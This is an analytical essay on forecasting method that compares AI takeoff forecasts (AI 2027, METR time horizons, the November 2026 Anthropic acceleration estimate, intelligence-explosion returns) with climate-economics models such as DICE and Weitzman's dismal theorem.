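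His revised model allowed the shrinkage α to vary. In most runs, the horizon now grew exponentially at first and switched to the superexponential curve at a randomly chosen task length. In about a quarter of runs, superexponential growth began at once, as before, and in about a tenth, growth slowed down. Lifland delayed the switch because he thought the argument from difficulty was stronger for long tasks. Going from 100 years to 1,000 years probably takes little extra skill, but it's less clear that going from one week to ten weeks is easier than going from one day to ten days.

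titotal found the delayed start odd, and noticed that it gave up one of the original arguments. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for the superexponential. That is correct, and it leaves the revised curve resting almost entirely on the argument from difficulty. Varying α was a clearer improvement, but it only covers curves of one family. However widely α varies, a positive value always gives a curve that reaches infinity.

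A year later, in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people still "strongly disagree" about how superexponential the horizon trend should be, and that the answer can vastly change the forecast. Partly for this reason, they added coding uplift and company revenue as anchors. They expect uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but say this matters much less.

The comparison in the table supports them. It applies both shapes to the two horizon thresholds, starting from 15 minutes, and to the uplift forecast, in which Kokotajlo's extra speed from AI has to grow from 1 to 19.

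| What the forecaster extrapolates | Doublings needed | Months if doubling time is constant | Months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| Horizon, 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Extra speed, 1 to 19 | 4.2 | 21 | 18 |

Changing the shape of the curve shifts the forecast by three years in the second row and three months in the last. The uplift forecast is less sensitive because its present value is closer to its target, not because it has better theory behind it. This is a good general reason to prefer an anchor whose present value is close to its target, even if that value is harder to measure. But such an anchor can still mislead if the curve levels off before the target, and if uplift levelled off at 10x, both columns would be wrong.

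### Running two forms and reporting both

Before fitting anything, a forecaster should write each trend as an equation. "Each doubling takes 10 percent less time" sounds moderate, but the algebra shows that the curve reaches infinity in finite time. The equation also shows whether that point falls within the forecast period. The forecaster can then try an absurd input, such as 15 nanoseconds, to check whether the result depends on what it should.

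The forecaster next chooses at least two forms that a well-informed critic would accept. They should fit the existing data about equally well, each have some mechanism behind them, and differ in their later predictions. For climate damage, these could be Nordhaus's and Weitzman's functions. For AI time horizons, they could be an exponential, a superexponential with a delayed start and, if the forecaster considers a stall realistic, a curve that levels off. Two superexponentials with different values of α would not be enough. The forecaster fits each form separately, because a fair test of a form uses the parameter values that suit it best.

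The results of each form belong in a separate row, with their own date and range. Combining them first can produce a number that describes neither form. In the 15-nanosecond test, the peak in 2026 came from one form and the median of 2035 came from the mixture. A reader who saw only the median would not have known that the simulation contained two incompatible accounts of AI progress. If a decision needs a single distribution, the forecaster can combine the rows afterwards and publish the weights. Lifland's reply to titotal came close to separate reporting, with figures that readers can weight for themselves. He wrote that his revised models gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and that someone who rejected the superexponential but accepted everything else would still get more than 10 percent.

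The forecaster can also calculate when the two forms' forecasts will differ enough to tell apart. From the same 15-minute start, the exponential reaches 95 minutes after a year and the *AI 2027* superexponential reaches 115, a difference of a fifth, which is far too small to detect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. After two years the forecasts are 10 and 38 hours, a factor of 3.7 apart, and the forecaster can start to use measurements to choose between the forms.

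At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by a little over four months, while the choice between titotal's surviving curves shifts it by years. The horizon curves separate as much in two years as climate damage functions do after about 4.7°C of warming. Takeoff forecasters can therefore run a test that climate economists can't, provided they name a date for the comparison in advance.

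## Stating a range without false precision

Several plausible values for each input and more than one set of equations produce many possible results, and readers want to know how likely each one is. Climate economists and AI forecasters usually estimate this with a Monte Carlo simulation, counting how often each result occurs across thousands of randomized runs. If the milestone arrives by January 2027 in a tenth of the runs, January 2027 is the 10th percentile.

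Running the model more times makes the percentiles steadier but no more accurate. If something happens in 4 percent of 10,000 runs, another 10,000 runs will nearly always give a figure between 3.4 and 4.6 percent. The true chance could still be 1 percent or 30 percent if the distributions or equations are wrong.

### Inputs that go together

The three-number uplift model is small enough to show the assumptions behind a simulation. Suppose AI now makes coders 1.2, 2 or 4 times as fast, the extra speed doubles every 3.5, 5 or 7 months, and the three values of each input are equally likely. An Automated Coder (AC) still arrives at 20x. There are only nine combinations, so we can list every result instead of drawing at random. The table gives the months from August 2026 until the AC.

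| Doubling time | Uplift today 4x | Uplift today 2x | Uplift today 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| 5 months | 13 | 21 | 33 |
| 7 months | 19 | 30 | 46 |

If the two inputs are independent, each cell has a one-in-nine chance. But the 4x and the 3.5 months both come from Anthropic's staff surveys, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. If high uplift always goes with fast doubling and low uplift with slow doubling, only the three cells on the diagonal from 9 to 46 months remain, each with a one-in-three chance. The middle result is still 21 months, but the earliest and latest dates are three times as likely. A simulation that draws its inputs independently leaves out this correlation, and adding runs doesn't correct the omission.

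### Invented distributions in an unknown equation

Pindyck (2017) argued that adding Monte Carlo simulation to climate IAMs would gain nothing, because nobody knows the right distributions for the inputs and the choice of distribution can change the results greatly. He had earlier compared three plausible distributions for future warming. All three had the same mean and variance, yet they implied very different amounts that society should be willing to pay to avoid the warming. The equations are uncertain too. If a modeller assumes that damage rises with the cube of temperature instead of the square, the same simulation gives a very different expected loss.

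These two problems make each other worse. Imagine one distribution in which warming is either 2°C or 4°C, with equal chances, and another with a 90 percent chance of 2⅔°C and a 10 percent chance of 6°C. Both have a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The expected loss of output is

| Distribution of warming | Nordhaus's damage function | Weitzman's damage function |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C or 4°C | 2.3% | 4.9% |
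| 2⅔°C or 6°C | 2.3% | 6.8% |

With Nordhaus's function, the choice of distribution hardly matters, because the expected value of a square depends only on the mean and variance. With Weitzman's steeper function, changing the distribution can add almost two percentage points. A modeller who tried several distributions with Nordhaus's function alone would miss this and conclude that the result was robust.

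Pindyck prefers simpler and more transparent methods. A sensitivity table fits that description better than a simulation, because each row connects a result to an assumption the reader can reject, while a simulation's percentiles blend all the assumptions together. But his claim that we learn nothing from such simulations is too strong, because they can show how inputs combine, as the nine-cell table does. A sensitivity table also doesn't give the probabilities of its rows, and someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for an early takeoff needs at least a rough estimate of those probabilities.

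### Risk inside the model

Climate economists have since developed methods that go beyond drawing inputs at random. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* distinguishes uncertainty about a fixed number, such as climate sensitivity, from risk, which remains random in every period. For example, no one can know beforehand whether an ice sheet will begin to collapse in a given decade. In an ordinary Monte Carlo run of DICE, the solver computes each plan using values drawn in advance. Averaging thousands of runs therefore gives the average choice of planners who each know their own future, which may differ from the best choice for a planner who doesn't.

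DSICE, a stochastic version of DICE built by Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek, has a planner who must act without that knowledge. In each period the chance of crossing a climate tipping point is

p = 1 − e^(−λ × (T − T*))

where T is the warming, T* is the threshold below which nothing tips, and λ is the hazard rate. If λ is 0.003 a year and warming stays 2°C above the threshold, the chance is 0.6 percent a year and 45 percent over a century.

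Before the tipping point, the social cost of carbon is well above the DICE figure, because cutting emissions may still prevent or delay the damage. It drops as soon as tipping begins. In the review, five interacting tipping risks raise the initial social cost of carbon almost eightfold. Uncertain economic growth and a single tipping point also each raise the cost, but together they raise it no more than one does alone.

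This work answers part of Pindyck's objection, because some of the distributions now have better sources than a modeller's guesses. The IPCC's 2021 report gives 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range for climate sensitivity, and a 2018 survey of experts on discounting found a median rate of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. But modellers still have to choose λ, and halving it lowers the chance over a century from 45 to 26 percent. The eightfold increase means that, if tipping points interact roughly as the model assumes, models without them greatly understate the cost of carbon.

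### The ranges of August 2026

On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these all-things-considered forecasts for the AC, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
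| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three ranges are five months apart and the late ends are 40 years apart, partly because stalled automation can delay the milestone for decades. All three forecasters used the same equations, so the differences come from their inputs and adjustments. A reader who saw only Kokotajlo's range, which is 39 months wide, would not know that a colleague using the same model considered a much later date quite possible.

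Giving the month also suggests more precision than anyone has. No evidence available in 2026 can distinguish October 2070 from 2065 or 2080 as a 90th percentile, so "around 2070" would be just as informative.

Lifland and colleagues took the agreement of their three methods for dating the AC as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust, while stressing that they remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo also made his own forecast slightly more confident because of it. But methods that share authors and equations count for less than their number suggests. If n methods have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the methods is worth as much as having

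n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For three methods and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.15.

The two methods agree suspiciously closely. Kokotajlo's range implies a standard deviation of about 15 months. If each method had errors that large, and the errors were independent, their dates would differ by 17 months on average. The dates are almost the same, most likely because the methods share their errors, so the agreement did not justify narrowing the range.

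### What METR found in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, compares the company's rate of progress since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 until then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers the noise around one way of fitting the trend, and other ways of analysing the scores give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on staffing and AI use. It judged overall that progress was about 2 times as fast, though its staff would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

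The confidence interval alone would have excluded 1.3, which METR's staff considered plausible. Publishing all of these ranges shows readers how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from the choice of method. Summaries easily lose this detail. For example, the summary line of a report by AP (2026) gives only the central figure, "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

METR credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues converted that figure into their 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

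The August dates for the AC have not been proven wrong, since the AC has not arrived. The forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, and the AC should come no later than that. That would put the AC near or before Kokotajlo's August median and in the early part of Lifland's range. But the outcome is unlikely to fall outside a range of 43 years. The forecast of the pace of progress was a stricter test because it had a near date and a narrow distribution, and the model did badly on it.

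The model seems to have been as wrong about the present as about the future. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The forecasters may therefore have given less than a 4 percent chance to something that was already close to true when they published. Outsiders who forecast a secretive company's progress need a wide distribution for where it stands today.

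A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) indicates how far off the August inputs may have been. The overall pace depends on training compute as well as software, so for software alone to double it, software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up. If experiments and labour matter equally to software progress, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's rough guess for today's speed-up in labour is 10 times, because ideas have also been getting harder to find during the months of faster progress.

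With Kokotajlo's August medians of 2x and five months, coding uplift would reach 10x only in December 2027. Coding uplift should, if anything, be higher than uplift across all research, which widens the gap. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, surprisingly close to the estimate of 10x, though staff have probably overestimated their uplift before.

### How strong the evidence is

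The 1.7x figure depends on METR's estimate of the total speed-up and on its guess about AI's share. If the causes multiply, and AI accounts for a share s of a total speed-up P, then the AI-driven speed-up is P^s. METR's central values are P = 2 and s = 0.8, which give 2^0.8, or 1.74. The table shows the results for other plausible values.

| Total speed-up | AI's share 50 percent | AI's share 80 percent |
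|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.31x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

Only three of the eight cells reach 1.7x. The 1.4x row is METR's figure with other developers' models included, and METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration never happened. The other is that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

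Outsiders have little evidence for assessing the 80 percent figure. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the material Anthropic redacted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgment of a small team that was itself unsure. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below 50 percent. Lorica reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips that run experiments instead. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

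software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Tadepalli infers the purchase of extra chips from the incentive to buy them, so the objection depends on that assumption. Even if AI caused the purchase, a forecast of takeoff through software alone should not count the chips' contribution as AI's, because such a takeoff requires AI to speed up research without more chips.

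Starting METR's baseline later could also make the baseline faster and the ratio smaller. It begins in March 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to these models. That acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

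Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, and AI could be a major factor without doubling the pace. The AI Futures Model describes only the leading company, so slower progress at DeepMind wouldn't refute the model, but it would make it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as typical of the industry.

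These doubts affect how much the surprise should lower anyone's trust in the model. As an illustration, take a reader who was 80 percent sure in August that Kokotajlo's distribution was sound, and who would otherwise have given a 1.7x speed-up a 30 percent chance. If the speed-up were certain, the reader's trust should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35 percent

But the reader has only METR's estimate. Suppose METR would produce an estimate like this 70 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 15 percent of the time if it were smaller. Trust in the August model then falls only to 69 percent. The model was probably too narrow, but redacted evidence can't show this as decisively as the 4 percent figure suggests.

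### New forecasts from the same company's data

Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a strong conclusion. They also forecast the SAR in several ways and called for a pause in development because the resulting dates were so early.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
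| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can drive takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods look more varied than the August ones, but most of them rely on data about Anthropic, either from METR's assessment or from the company and its staff. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason. A forecast made by people outside the AI Futures Project, using another company's data, would be a better check than a seventh method.

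The February date raises the problem that Pindyck described. Selecting the runs that match new evidence is a sound way to update a model if its equations are right. But this evidence was so unlikely under the model that it puts the equations in doubt, and the selected runs still use them. The result also depends on which evidence the runs must match. When Lifland and colleagues required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, the dates became later, because the runs that matched both had slower growth.

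Other readers of the METR report reached less extreme conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He considers many of the revisions overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace, but he worries that some people are overreacting. He points out that past observations are noisy and that a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move a predicted date dramatically.

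### Whether Lifland's adjustments helped

In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032. He had made a similar adjustment before, when the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a comparable milestone and he published 2030 as his own forecast. By December 2025 he thought his earlier forecast looked closer to the truth than the model's, and he took this as support for adjusting again.

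But no such AI had arrived in either year, so Lifland was judging his old forecast by his newer opinion. By his opinion of November 2026, both adjustments went in the wrong direction. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the unadjusted models' dates were already too late, and each adjustment added a year or more to the error. Like the earlier judgment, this one relies on his opinion at the time, and if 2027 passes without an AC, the adjustments may look right again.

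Lifland's two reasons should be treated differently. A shortage of data is a specific omission that would delay the AC, and forecasters can watch for signs of it. An undiscovered mistake could make the forecast too early or too late. In 2026 the most important error seems to have been underestimating how much AI was already helping, which made the forecasts too late. Unless a forecaster has evidence that mistakes usually make a model's dates too early, unknown error is a reason to widen the range at both ends without moving the median. Lifland did extend the late end, raising his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

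Halstead's adjustments in August were easier to inspect. He thought the model's probabilities for the AC arriving, 70 percent by January 2030 and almost 90 percent by January 2035, were overconfident, so he lowered them to 60 and 80 percent. His rules for takeoff require it to last at least six months in a quarter of runs, to allow for steps in real research that the model omits. He also capped its length at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, because the model doesn't include the automation of chip research. The numbers are guesses, but a reader who rejects the six-month minimum can remove it and see what changes. Readers can't do this when a forecaster moves a median by feel, unless the forecaster also publishes how many months each reason added.

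## Handling extreme outcomes

A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile leaves out a fifth of the forecaster's probability, and for some decisions that fifth matters most. Pindyck argues that the social cost of carbon depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe. In AI forecasts, the extremes are a thousandfold improvement in software within months and a stall that lasts for decades or permanently.

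### Why doubt about feedback is lopsided

Climate sensitivity is a good place to start, because its extreme values come from the feedback formula W / (1 − k). In the symbols that climate scientists use, it is

λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

where λ is climate sensitivity, λ₀ is the warming without feedback, and f is the strength of all the feedbacks together. With λ₀ at about 1.2°C, three evenly spaced values of f give very unevenly spaced results.

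| Feedback f | Warming | Change in warming if f is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.4°C | 0.05°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C | 0.1°C |
| 0.80 | 6.0°C | 0.3°C |

Someone who is equally unsure in both directions about f, with 0.65 in the middle, should therefore worry more about high warming than about low. Lowering f by 0.15 takes away 1.0°C, and raising it by 0.15 adds 2.6°C. The last column follows from a rule that Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker published in 2007. As long as the doubt about f is small, the standard deviation of warming is roughly

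λ₀ × σ / (1 − f)²

where σ is the standard deviation of f. The same error in f does about six times as much damage to the forecast at 0.80 as at 0.50.

The formula also produces a fat tail, meaning that the probability of larger values falls more slowly than exponentially. Warming exceeds 12°C if f is above 0.90, 24°C if f is above 0.95, and 48°C if f is above 0.975. Each doubling of the warming threshold halves the gap between f and 1. If f is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that gap, the probability of exceeding the threshold also halves, whereas under a bell curve for warming it would fall almost to zero. Such a simple formula would stop describing the climate long before 48°C, but the example shows that the tail depends on what the modeller assumes about f near 1, where there are no data.

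Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a normal distribution, and the US working group used their distribution of warming in all three of its models. Pindyck thinks the group probably understated the uncertainty, because nobody knows that f is normally distributed or what its mean and spread are. Later evidence has narrowed the range. In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, which corresponds to an f between 0.52 and 0.70, well below the values that produce the worst outcomes.

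### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman drew a drastic conclusion from fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. His answer, which he called the dismal theorem, rests on three assumptions:

1. An extra unit is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, so its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
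2. People have a limited record from which to learn how much future consumption might vary. Even if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, they don't know how wide the curve is, and averaging over the possible widths gives a fat tail.
3. Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

The expected value of the guaranteed unit is then infinite, and people should sacrifice almost everything they have now to secure it.

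As a made-up example, suppose η is 2 and the chance that consumption halves n times is 1 percent divided by n⁴. Each halving makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable. Going from ten halvings to eleven lowers the probability by about a third but quadruples the value, so the terms in the sum keep growing. Under a bell curve, the probability would eventually fall by more than a factor of four at each step, and the sum would be finite.

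Putting a floor under consumption also makes the sum finite, but its size then depends on where the floor is set. If nothing goes wrong, the extra unit is worth 1. The catastrophes in the example add 0.18 to that if consumption can halve at most seven times, 1.8 if it can halve ten times, and about 99,000 if it can halve twenty times. Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite price, and set a floor himself. He concluded that, in practice, a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the modeller treats the worst cases.

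Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted the second condition would also spend any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin from an asteroid, which no society does.

Pindyck made a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a fat tail alone doesn't justify drastic action, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more action than a fat-tailed one. If a 5 percent chance that consumption falls by three quarters, with no chance of anything worse, replaced the fat tail in the example above, it would add 0.8. That is more than the fat tail adds with a floor at seven halvings,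 but less than it adds with a floor at ten.

The replies eliminate the infinite price, but the practical lesson still holds because a modeller can't determine from data whether to put the floor at seven halvings or ten, and that choice changes the result tenfold.

### Tipping points

A modeller can avoid this difficulty by leaving catastrophes out, and critics accuse the builders of DICE of doing so. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* traces the omission to a misreading of a 2008 survey. Timothy Lenton and colleagues had asked experts about tipping points, at which a small extra push moves part of the climate system into a different state. Nordhaus cited the survey in the DICE manual to justify a smooth damage function, and wrote elsewhere that the survey found no critical tipping point with a time horizon under 300 years below 3°C of warming.

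Lenton's survey named Arctic summer sea ice, at 0.5 to 2°C of warming, and the Greenland ice sheet, at 1 to 2°C, as the greatest threats. It also listed at least five others that might tip before 2100. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after tipping, not how long it would take to tip. Lenton is among those making this charge, so he is defending his own work, but he is also well placed to know what the survey meant.

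Nordhaus's work did not entirely omit extreme outcomes. He had estimated that a collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe would cost 25 percent of world GDP, which he later raised to 30 percent. He gave it a probability of only 0.6 percent with 3°C of warming and 3.4 percent with 6°C. Even so, avoiding it was worth 1 percent of GDP in the first case, about half of all the damage he estimated, and 7 percent in the second, most of the damage.

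A modeller who underestimates the probability of an extreme event therefore omits much of its expected damage, and one who leaves the event out omits all of it. The eightfold rise in the social cost of carbon in stochastic versions of DICE supports this. Choosing a smooth curve greatly affected the result and made it look more certain.

### When AI does the research

Takeoff models have a feedback of their own. If software efficiency S grows as cumulative research effort raised to the power r, doubling S requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient also supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

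length of each doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the ratio q of each doubling time to the previous one is below 1, so the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series. If the first doubling takes time T, infinitely many doublings fit into a total time of T / (1 − q). The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings | Months for infinitely many |
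|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

T / (1 − q) has the same form as λ₀ / (1 − f). A sum that grows without limit is a disaster in the climate, but in a takeoff it means the explosion never comes, and the danger lies in a small sum. Symmetric uncertainty around r = 1.2 again skews the outcomes, this time towards delay, because r = 1.4 brings the explosion forward by less than four months, while r = 1.0 prevents it altogether.

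A forecast of ability at a given date has a long tail on the fast side, whereas a forecast of dates tends to have one on the slow side. After six months, software is about 21 times as efficient if r is 0.8, 64 times if it is 1.0 and 590 times if it is 1.2. If r is 1.4, the formula reaches infinity before the six months are over. Two forecasters who use the same model will therefore tend to show readers opposite tails if one publishes only a date and the other only a level of ability.

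Software can't improve forever, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) lowers r by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 years of AI progress away at recent rates, and call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

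They also allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. If doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by a factor of only 2^p, the ratio becomes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). The threshold stays at r = 1, but doubling times change more gradually. With their median p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 29 months in total instead of 9.

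### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, a figure for computer vision, and adjusted it by judgment. They doubled it to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it further for improvements made after training. They then lowered it to account for the lack of new chips for experiments, algorithms that researchers find only when they move to larger hardware, and the tendency of fields to become harder as they mature. They finished at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The doubling alone moved the estimate by much more than the distance between 1.2 and the threshold.

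Software progress can let the same chips run more AI researchers, and it can widen the range of research tasks AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates these two improvements, which r usually combines. In its model, an explosion requires both to happen fast enough. A million copies of an AI that can't do some essential task will have to wait for people to do it, and an AI that can do every task achieves little if there are few copies of it.

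For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07. For the second, he uses METR's time horizons and gets 3.45, which is well above 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old to support such an estimate.

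He compares his efficiency figure with earlier estimates of r, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one that Ege Erdil and colleagues derived from chess programs.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted by judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
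| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

No range lies entirely below 1, and only the one for language models lies entirely above it. The table is at most weak evidence for an explosion, because the central values are close to the threshold and the studies measure different things over different years. The growth rate of efficiency is the input most worth estimating better. In Tadepalli's simulations, it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of growth rates produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

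The threshold also matters less in the first year than the attention it gets suggests. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress could still be very fast for a couple of years. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, and ignoring the ceiling, three years' worth of AI progress (roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT) takes about 6 months if r is 1.2, 9 months if it is 1.0 and 17 months if it is 0.8. If the initial speed-up is 2 instead of 8, all three periods are four times as long.

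### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that experiments need chips. Tadepalli's model includes the compute used to run AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, fixing the number of chips would halve his return from 1.07 to about 0.54, and each doubling would take 1.8 times as long as the one before.

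The data don't settle whether to make this correction. It would be unnecessary if Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of substitution between labour and compute is right, but if their lower estimate is right, even a halved return would be too high. The lower estimate allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. Davidson and Houlden use that same growth to support a higher r. They argue that because frontier experiments have grown along with the supply of chips, companies can't run many more of them than before, so new chips may have contributed less to past progress than they seem to have.

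In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback loop as it works now, before full automation. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, the gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency. For the product to reach 1, each extra point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports, they roughly estimate that each point has made research 9 percent more productive since the launch of coding agents, which gives a product of about 0.6.

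That calculation dates from September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its authors thought the loop was getting stronger. The calculation is also compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues add a possibility between an explosion and a stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each take half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Progress speeds up and then stops speeding up, even without a setback. Anthropic's recent doubling of pace could be the beginning of an explosion or a growth spurt, so a forecaster who extrapolates from it should include runs of both.

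### Which tail gets the attention

Climate modellers built the standard integrated assessment models around moderate warming and damage that rises smoothly, and left catastrophe to a footnote or a separate study. AI takeoff forecasts, by contrast, often lead with the extreme case, as *AI 2027* does, and give less prominence to the possibility that progress stalls.

Critics think forecasters give stalls too little weight. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain in algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that explosive growth usually meets friction and bends into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. They don't know where the bend would come for AI, and think progress could continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade or could run into the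 limits of current methods by then.

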